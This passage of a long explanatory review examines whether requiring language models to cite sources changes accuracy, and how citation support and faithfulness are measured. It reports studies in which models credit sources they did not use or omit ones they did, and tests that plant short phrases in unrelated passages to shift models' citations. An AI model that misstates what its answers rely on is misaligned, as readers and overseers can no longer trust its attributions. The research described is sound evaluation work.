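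With repair or constraints, citation rates rose to about 90% on BioASQ and 74% on ExpertQA, but scores fell. On ExpertQA, constrained answers scored about ten points below uncited ones. Some of that drop may come from refusals, which the software returns when the model repeatedly fails to produce a valid citation.

Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the prompted scores because they think a correct answer without a source isn't good enough. That is reasonable if the goal is sourced answers, but a correct "no" without a citation still counts if the goal is fewer false answers. By that measure, the figures suggest that enforcing citations made these answers worse.

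The uncited BioASQ score of 38.6 also looks too low to be a fair baseline. The measure, macro-F1, averages a system's scores on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". If three-quarters of the correct answers were "yes", tossing a coin would score about 47, and a model given the relevant abstracts should do better than that. Perhaps the uncited model answered "yes" to almost everything, or the scorer failed to recognise some of its answers. Either would exaggerate the benefit of citing.

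### A test with video

Yan and colleagues ran a simpler comparison. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model that accepts video and sound, to reason step by step through multiple-choice questions about short silent clips. When they also told it to cite the relevant seconds after each sentence that used the video, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 55.3%.

Multiple choice makes this a cleaner measure of correctness than word overlap, and the clips and questions stayed the same. The 17-point drop is large, but the model was also bad at citing. Only 31% of its video answers contained a valid citation, and when it cited sound clips it often copied the time span from the example in the instruction. The researchers also limited each answer to 512 tokens (word fragments), so some cited answers may have run out of space before the final choice. The result shows that a citation instruction can make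 a weak model less accurate, but it is little evidence of how the instruction would affect a strong model reading text.

### Changing the wording

Gao and colleagues compared a mild citation requirement with a strict one. The mild prompt briefly told ChatGPT to cite the search results properly, while the longer, strict prompt demanded a citation for every factual claim and set limits on the number of citations. The strict prompt raised citation recall from 69.6% to 73.6%. The share of expected answers rose only from 39.5% to 40.4%, which is close to the variation between repeated runs.

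Including examples of cited answers in the prompt had a similar effect. With no examples, ChatGPT gave 41.9% of the expected answers and had a citation recall of 69.3%. With two examples, it gave 40.4% of the expected answers and had a citation recall of 73.6%.

Gao and colleagues also generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness changed from 40.4% to 40.2%. On the Reddit questions, recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3%, and correctness fell from 12.0% to 11.4%. The model and the passages stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that better-supported answers need not be more correct. But both correctness measures count expected content, so they would not show a drop in added false claims.

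Weller and colleagues tested models without supplying sources. They thought a model told to answer "according to Wikipedia" might recall reliable text instead of guessing. They measured copying by the share of 25-character strings in the output that also appear in Wikipedia. Asking ChatGPT to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised that share from 32.8% to 37.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

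The effect on correctness depended on the prompt's wording. "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised accuracy from 32.9% to 34.8% on Natural Questions and from 77.8% to 78.8% on TriviaQA's quiz questions. A prompt that introduced "a direct quote" from Wikipedia lowered accuracy to 27.6% and 70.1%, respectively. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 gained more from the first prompt, with a relative improvement of about a fifth on Natural Questions.

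In a hand check of 200 answers, 20% of those with the least copied text were false, compared with 6% of those with the most. This doesn't prove that copying prevents errors, because models copy more when a question is about well-known people and things, and those questions are probably easier.

### Why citing might help or hurt

A model that must cite specific sentences may read the text more closely and rely less on memory. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared answers by hand and concluded that their citation-trained model found evidence better and invented less. They also suggest that the sentence numbers help the model track which parts of a document it has covered, whereas the model trained without citations drew mostly on the beginning.

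Prompting alone doesn't seem to make models read the supplied documents evenly. In the FullCite experiment, 81.8% of the prompted models' BioASQ citations went to the first two of five documents.

None of these experiments directly measures whether a citation requirement makes a model rely less on memory. One way to test this would be to change a fact in the supplied document and count how often the model repeats the changed version, with and without the requirement. A model that relied more on the document would repeat the changed fact more often, and so give more false answers.

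Citing could also make answers worse because the model has to answer and format citations at the same time. The video result and the seven models' losses on long documents fit this explanation. When GLM-4 answered without citations and then added them in a separate step, its correctness ratio was 100%, compared with 95% when it did both at once. But the separate step did not change the answer's wording, so it could neither harm nor improve the answer.

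To show that divided effort is the cause, an experiment would need a control task that is equally fiddly but involves no sources, such as numbering every sentence. Naboulsi used a similar control for length in the closed-book experiment, but the three experiments with supplied material compare citing only with plain answering.

The model may also copy safe fragments instead of combining what several sources contain. When Gao and colleagues tried copying the first two sentences of the top search result, this gave only 18.9% of the expected answers, less than half of ChatGPT's share. The result shows how many expected answers copying can miss, but it doesn't measure how often models copy. The drop that Weller and colleagues found with the direct-quote prompt supports the same conclusion, though only for recall from memory.

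*Cited but Not Verified* suggests that drawing on more passages dilutes a model's attention and leads it to mix up facts. Among the research systems it compared, OpenAI's models cited the most, but fewer of their claims matched the cited page than Claude Opus 4.5's did. The paper did not test its explanation by varying the number of citations within one model, and it checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

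### Frontier models

A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that gives frontier models the same documents and varies only the citation requirement.

Outsiders will find this experiment hard to run on commercial products, because the products cite sources whether or not the user asks. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, added "List your Sources." to the questions. The average number of citations rose only from 16.6 to 19.9. Almost all of the increase came from ChatGPT, and Google's AI Overview gave slightly fewer citations when asked. Comparing products doesn't help much either. Across the six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few systems.

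Zhang, Chen and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They wrote 222 clinical questions with the help of a language model, retrieved relevant sections for each question from four medical guidelines, and gave the same sections to fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim.

The set-up eliminates differences in retrieval, and software can remove the quotations and leave complete sentences. But the researchers scored whether the quotations supported the claims, not whether the claims were correct. To measure the effect of requiring quotations, they would need to run the same models on the same sections without the instruction to quote, then have clinicians count the false claims and omissions in both sets without knowing which set each answer came from.

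## How often the cited source supports the claim

Researchers have measured support far more often than truth, because they can compare a claim with the page it cites without deciding whether the claim is true. Most split an answer into claims, open the cited pages, judge whether each page supports its claim, and calculate how often it does. Choices at each step can change the result by tens of percentage points.

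The baseline comes from Liu and colleagues, who put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and human annotators checked the answers.

| System, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
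| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

YouChat lowered the average recall, which was 65.0% for the other three engines. Recall was also higher on Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer (58.5%) than on the essay questions (44.3%), which rarely have a ready-made answer online.

Bing Chat probably had high precision because it copied. Its sentences were the closest to the wording of the cited pages. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but didn't answer the question.

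### Splitting the answer into claims

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and count only the citations inside it. *Cited but Not Verified* also works sentence by sentence, but applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. SourceCheckup, a study of medical answers that its researchers summarise in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), is less strict and passes a statement if any source cited in the answer supports it.

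Suppose an answer has three sentences and a single citation, at the end of the third. The cited page supports the first and third sentences but not the second. The same answer then gets very different scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Citation precision (Liu and colleagues) | 1 of 1 citations |
| Sentences covered by the final citation (*Cited but Not Verified*) | 2 of 3 |
| Statements supported by any source in the answer (SourceCheckup) | 2 of 3 |
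| Citation recall (Liu and colleagues) | 1 of 3 sentences |
| Answers with every statement supported (SourceCheckup) | 0 of 1 answers |

A sentence can also contain several claims, so *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract smaller claims, each with its citation. The researchers compared the model with two human annotators on ten answers. It extracted 128 claims, wrongly included one, and missed none that the annotators had found.

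Their extractor deliberately skips statements that have no citation, so a model isn't penalized for leaving a doubtful statement unsourced. A check limited to cited claims would miss the errors that Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?*, where a Westlaw legal research tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removes citations to cases flagged as bad law but leaves the text in place.

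### Opening the page

Paywalls and bot blockers can keep a checker from opening a page, and the page may have changed since the model read it. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* judged web pages as they stood when reviewed and did not systematically use archived copies, so an edit to a page could turn a good citation into a bad one, or the reverse.

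A checker may also read too little of the page. *Cited but Not Verified* cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when judging whether they were relevant, and does not specify whether its fact check used the same limit. If it did, a claim supported only further down the page would have failed the check.

Fan and colleagues' software retrieves the full text of sources, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words that seem most relevant to the claim. They compared it with SAFE, an older checker that reads only the snippets in search results. One claim cited a physics review for the effect of hypothetical particles called leptoquarks on a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets did not cover the point, while the new software found the passage in the review. The new software agreed with the human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about support, compared with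 81.8% for SAFE.

### Judging support

People can read the same source and still disagree about whether it supports a claim. Fan and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions. Most of their disagreements arose because one wanted the source to contain the claim's own terms, while the other accepted a source that clearly expressed the same idea.

Automated judges have the same difficulty. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping physics students who are stuck, and gave sample questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The book recommends teaching students strategies instead of solving problems for them, but it doesn't contain those questions. Fan and colleagues' judge rejected the citation, but the human annotators accepted it.

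In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They generated a report on 25 topics and planted errors in it. One planted claim cites a calculus textbook for the statement that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the textbook defines it as an infinite one. Six models judged whether the source supported the claim in 624 pairs of claims and citations, and they disagreed on 115. A human reviewer checked all the decisions and settled the disputed ones.

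Leung and colleagues then scored eight models against the resulting labels. The models' agreement with the labels on support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model was clearly the best, and models with similar overall scores made different mistakes. Some accepted too many bad citations, while others rejected too many good ones.

This bias goes straight into the published rate:

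measured support = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the true share of citations that support their claims, a is the share of those that the judge rejects, and b is the share of the rest that it accepts. Suppose s is 50%. A strict judge that rejects 20% of supporting citations and accepts 5% of the others gives a measured support rate of 42.5%. A lenient judge that rejects 5% of supporting citations and accepts 20% of the others gives 57.5%. Both judges are right 87.5% of the time, about as often as Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with the annotators.

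### Turning judgements into a rate

Some studies count supported claims and others count fully supported answers, which makes a large difference when answers are long. If each citation has a 95% chance of supporting its claim, independently of the others, only about 60% of answers with ten claims will be fully supported.

Refusals can also change the rate, because a system that declines hard questions has fewer chances to cite a source that doesn't support its claim. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of Liu and colleagues' queries, while the other three engines answered nearly all of them.

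Rates from different studies can't be used to rank systems, because the studies differ in their questions, answer lengths, rules for attaching citations to sentences, and judges. For example, Perplexity's citation precision was 72.7% in 2023, and 47.7% of GPT-5.4's claims passed the fact check in *Cited but Not Verified*, but these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 cites less accurately than Perplexity did three years earlier. Comparisons within one study are safer, because most of these choices stay the same.

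### What search changes

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. Coding answers rarely have sources, so the benchmark checks them for invented software packages and functions instead.

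In the other three fields, the researchers used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five claims per answer. A claim fails on its reference if the cited work does not exist or the details are wrong. It fails on content if the work does not fully support it. For example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

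These are the failure rates for research questions:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

A claim with a bad reference automatically fails on content too, so the last column, the share of claims whose reference is correct but doesn't support them, is the difference between the other two. With search, both models made far fewer reference errors. Claude Opus 4.5 also halved its share in the last column. That share barely changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, so almost all of its improvement came from getting references right.

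Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains the gap between the models. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from citing pages it could read.

Search helped less with law. With search, the share of claims that failed on either count fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

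Because the models had to cite sources in both conditions, these differences measure the effect of search, not of the citation requirement. To add a condition without citations, the researchers would need another way to establish whether each claim is true, since the judge checks each claim against the cited text.

The judge is accurate enough to detect differences this large. On more than 120 claims from ten answers about research, it agreed with the annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions. On 100 legal claims, a human agreed with it on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions. The legal figures may be somewhat high, because the annotator reviewed the judge's decisions instead of labelling the claims from scratch.

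### Research agents that cite more

*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, covers research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Across the eleven frontier models it tested, the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet rose from 51.8% in version 4.5 to 58.7% in version 4.6, but Claude Opus fell from 76.8% to 54.2% between the same versions, and GPT fell from 58.8% in version 5.2 to 47.7% in version 5.4.

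OpenAI's models, which cited the most, scored between 39% and 59%, while Anthropic's scored between 52% and 77%. This can't show that citing more causes errors, because the models differ in many other ways, including how they search and how specific their claims are.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took two models and changed only the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that each could make:

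| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of claims that passed fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Each model is compared with itself, so differences between companies cannot explain the decline. The decline fits the researchers' view that models mix up facts when they draw on too many passages.

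The scoring method may account for part of the decline. The fact check compares a claim with one cited page at a time, and any facts missing from that page count against the claim. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that cites one page for the claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and another for the claim that it lowers cholesterol. Their rules count both citations as correct because each page supports half of the sentence, but a check of one page at a time could fail both. An agent that searches more has more pages to combine, so its score could fall even if it made no additional mistakes.

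The experiment also varied searching rather than citing, and the paper reports no sample sizes or error margins for it. To test whether citing more causes errors, researchers could give a model a fixed set of pages, vary the number of citations it must provide, and check each sentence against all its sources together.

Combining pages does seem difficult for these systems. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that divide the work between several models. Typically, one model summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers checked sampled sentences against the material each model had received.

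The components that handled one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the component that summarised all the pages from a search at once made mistakes in 62%. The systems use different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator. Only about 31% of those were statements that the orchestrator's material did not support. In the rest, the statement matched the material, but the orchestrator relied on uncited notes or left out some or all of the citations. Such statements lower the support rate even if they are true. The exact split is uncertain because Hirsch and colleagues' automated labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

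Citation recall rose by about five percentage points when the orchestrator was told not to use uncited notes and was given extracts from the pages instead of another model's notes. Some of the loss in recall therefore seems to occur as text passes from one model to the next.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A search in early December 2026 found no support rates for models released that autumn.

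### Medicine and law

Specialists have checked citations in medicine and law, where a misread source can do harm, but the models they tested are now old. SourceCheckup tested five models on 1,200 medical questions, and its preliminary results date from February 2024. Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources, and a version of GPT-4 judged the rest. The model agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

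The best system was GPT-4 with web search. Its links worked, but up to 30% of its statements lacked support from the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would have only a 17% chance of being fully supported, but slightly more than half of the answers were.

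The clustering is partly explained by where the questions came from. GPT-4 with search did best on questions based on medical reference sites and worst on questions from a Reddit forum, where its sources fully supported only 30% of answers. Stanford HAI points out that patients asking their own questions are therefore the most likely to get unsupported answers.

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools in the spring of 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about a sixth of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in a third.

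Part of the gap comes from the length of the answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate largely because it declined to answer, or gave no sources, on 62% of the questions.

All three commercial tools did better than GPT-4, which was told to cite case law but had no search. As in HalluHard, every system cited sources, so the comparison is about retrieval. It isolates retrieval less well than HalluHard does, because the commercial tools differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

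LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case exists, but another judge wrote the opinion.

### How models misread sources

Some claims are unsupported because the system used the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", a similar but unrelated term.

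Models also stretch findings beyond what the source covers. In HalluHard, a model cited a trademark case about the product name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns and double meanings. The automated judge accepted the citation, but the human annotator rejected it because the opinion does not set out that rule. Automated checks may therefore undercount such errors. In a more dangerous example from SourceCheckup, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but cited a source that discusses only biphasic ones, which generally use less energy.

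Leaving out a qualification can reverse a source's practical meaning. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. In that case, the Missouri Supreme Court described the law and then struck it down, but the answer did not mention that the law was struck down.

Other errors arise when a model merges several sources. Liu and colleagues analysed an answer stating that the James Webb Space Telescope had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and the Pillars of Creation". One cited page reports that Webb had confirmed an exoplanet for the first time, and the other describes its new image of the Pillars. The model seems to have taken the word "image" from the second page and applied it to the exoplanet.

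Sometimes a model reports the opposite of what the source says. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail, the tool got the court's decision backwards. In another, it cited a case about the online game Second Life and said the court had recognised players' intellectual property rights, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

A claim can still be true despite some of these errors. The citation may point to the wrong document even though the statement is accurate, and a stretched finding may happen to be correct. But reversing a ruling or omitting "struck down" almost always makes the claim false.

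The two tools' errors also need different remedies. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more, because Westlaw's tool had often found a relevant case and then misinterpreted it.

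## Answers formed first and sources attached afterwards

If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attaches a page that agrees, the citation is correct even though the model never used the page. This post-rationalization can also produce wrong citations. In a variant of the example, Wallat and colleagues describe a model that cites a document praising Berlin's nightlife for the same claim, because it already had its answer and looked for a page containing the word "Berlin".

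If a model decided on every claim before looking for a source, its answers would be no more accurate than closed-book answers, except where it dropped claims for which it found no source.

### Removing the source

A citation is faithful only if the cited document affected the claim. Researchers can test this by changing or removing the document and checking whether the claim changes. If they change Germany's capital from Berlin to Bonn in the document and the model still answers Berlin, the answer did not depend on the document.

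However, the model may have taken the answer from the document the first time, then used its memory or another document once the original was gone. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model didn't need the document, though a change would be good evidence that it did.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models trivia questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any supplied information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in the four reruns.

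Nine of the models acknowledged suggestions that had influenced their answers in 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These results show that frontier models are poor at reporting what their answers depended on, even when told to. The test used suggestions from users, so it doesn't measure how often models misreport their use of web pages.

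Removing documents can also reveal influence from those the model didn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that answered whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly said that both were American and cited exactly the two articles the benchmark lists as evidence. When the researchers removed documents one at a time, removing one of the cited articles had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. Some of those changes may be noise, since almost any edit to a prompt can alter a model's output.

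A finer test in *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the answer fixed and calculates how much less likely its exact wording becomes without a given document d:

influence of d = [log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except d)] ÷ number of tokens in the answer

This measure can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. But it includes influence on wording as well as content, so a document could score highly because the model copied its phrasing for a fact already learned in training.

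### Moving a citation with a few words

In a different test, Wallat and colleagues added irrelevant text to documents to see whether a model's citations would change. Faithful citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. The researchers took short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" from cited answers by Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They added these phrases to other documents and asked the questions again.

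When the phrase planted in a random document reappeared in the new answer, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its five passages.

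Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked, which was to run the same passages without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim, the control rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt. The control matters more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, all answers cited those passages somewhere, compared with 79% to 90% after planting, so the high rate after planting is not evidence of post-rationalization.

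The main results cover passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. They compare the base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. For these agents the reward came mainly from matching the correct final answer. The figures are the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words:

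| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's rate on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one citation in seven. The three sets together give 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight.

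Rewarding correct answers did not make citations more faithful. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but the only statistically significant change was a three-point worsening for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because the agents lost no reward for citing the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding their test to the reward. Their comparison is limited because they gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches, and because they had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

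The one-in-seven figure is the share of citations that a crudely altered passage can attract, which may differ from the share that are unfaithful in ordinary answers. Citations may be post-rationalized even if they stay in place, and a citation that moves may be defensible, because the altered passage now contains some of the claim's words and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second possibility and did not check any of the flagged cases by hand. Still, a citation that moves while the answer stays the same is a poor guide to where the answer came from.

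Layout alone can also influence citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of search agents, turned the sentences of 113 pages into bulleted lists without changing a word. The estimated effect on citation credit was 6.7 percentage points.

### Inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce citations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, simple factual questions such as the capital of Uganda, and ran each question twice. In one run the model had a short document containing the answer, and in the other it had an irrelevant one. The researchers then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, to see which pieces made it more likely to open a citation bracket.

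They found many components contribute. Some early ones respond when a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appears in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests the model cites partly because the names match, whether or not it used the document.

When van Dort and Heuss made the model components that promote citing 20% stronger, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Answering and citing therefore seem to be partly separate processes, and a developer could get many more citations without better answers.

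However, this evidence is narrow, because it comes from one small model that mostly worked from a single document at a time. The documents contained the answers, so there may have been little room for accuracy to improve. The researchers also did not trace the components that produce the answer, so they can't say how far these overlap with the citation components. When they amplified the citation components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so answering and citing are evidently not fully independent.

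Other evidence suggests that models keep some record of where an answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a question and a one-sentence document, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document was "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and named the document as the source. When it was a sentence about snow, they gave the same answer but named their own knowledge.

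If the models worked this out by checking whether the document matched the answer, swapping the document after the answer should have changed the report. It never did. But when the researchers replaced the internal state stored while the model processed the question and wrote the answer with the state from another run, the report changed to match that run every time. (They kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and report.)

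This is evidence against the idea that models just look for a match when asked about their sources. But the stored state may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The experiment also tested replies to a direct question, and a model may not use the same stored state when it writes citations into an answer.

### Accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews

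If answering and citing are partly separate, a system could become more accurate while its citations get worse. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking generated biographies, had already found that Perplexity's citations tracked factual precision poorly. In a larger test for The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi examined AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's article, gives the results for 4,326 searches in each of two rounds:

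| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all answers | 54% | 40% |

The last row follows from the other two. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives 39% for the February round. Between the two rounds, Google's answers became more accurate, but their links supported them less well.

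The test does not show why. Gemini 3 may have drawn more of its answers from training and relied less on the pages, but Oumi did not remove or change any pages, so it could not measure what the answers depended on.

Longer answers could also explain part of the change. Oumi judged correctness only by the answer to the question asked, but it judged support by every claim in the overview. An overview that gives the right date and adds one unsupported detail therefore counts as correct but not fully supported. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, lengthening the overviews from four claims to eight would raise the share without full support from 34% to 57%. Neither account gives the number of claims per overview.

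Another explanation is that many of Google's links point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the overviews only with those passages, not the whole page. Webb concedes that Google's model may have used other text on the page, or sources that Google did not show. Oumi found that the cited passages did not support a third of the claims, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which used different queries and checked the cited pages, found 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported.

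Google's description of its system makes this explanation plausible. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes documentation that Google published in November 2026. The model writes its response from search results, then "cites and links to the pages that support the information", which Google calls "corroboration". The choice of links to display also depends on page layout and the diversity of sources, so the displayed links may leave out a page that shaped the answer. Google had moved its search to a Gemini 4 model by the time it published the documentation, so Oumi's percentages describe an earlier system.

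A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". Its questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. Google objected that the benchmark contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

Google's point about realistic searches is a good reason not to apply the percentages to everyday use. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary searches. But both rounds used the same benchmark, so its difficulty and errors can't easily explain why accuracy and support moved in opposite directions.

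Oumi used language models to judge both correctness and support, which is a further source of error. Webb cites a human check of 25 accurate overviews that put the support judge's error rate at about 3% or less, but that sample is too small to rule out a considerably higher rate.

### Whether it matters if the source agrees

A defender of these systems could say that how the model arrived at a claim doesn't matter, as long as the source supports it. People often remember a fact first and look up a reference later, and a reader who opens the source finds the same evidence either way.

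A source found afterwards can be stronger evidence than one the model copied from. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is independent corroboration if the model would have given that answer anyway, but adds no evidence if the model borrowed the answer from the user. The same reasoning applies to web pages. A claim copied from a page is supported only by that page, but if the model recalls the claim from training and a page found afterwards contains the same claim, the reader may have two separate pieces of evidence.

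A model's answer and the page it cites are separate evidence for a claim only if the model did not learn the claim from that page or from another text with the same origin. Much of the text models are trained on comes from the web, so the answer and the page may both derive from one Wikipedia article. In that case, their agreement adds little evidence that the claim is true.

The value of the agreement also depends on how the system searched. By Bayes' rule,

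odds that the claim is true, given a supporting source = prior odds × P(finds a supporting source | true) ÷ P(finds a supporting source | false)

Suppose a model's claims are true 80% of the time, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and a page on the topic has a 60% chance of supporting a claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If the system opens one page and that page supports the claim, the odds rise twelvefold to 48 to 1, and the claim is 98% likely to be true.

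If the system instead opens up to 20 pages and cites the first one that agrees, it will almost always find support for a true claim. But if errors on the pages are independent, it will also find support for a false claim 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time. The odds that the claim is true then rise only to about 6 to 1, or 86%. In both cases the reader sees a claim with one supporting page. Searching for the claim's own wording could make the bias worse, because it favours pages that repeat the claim.

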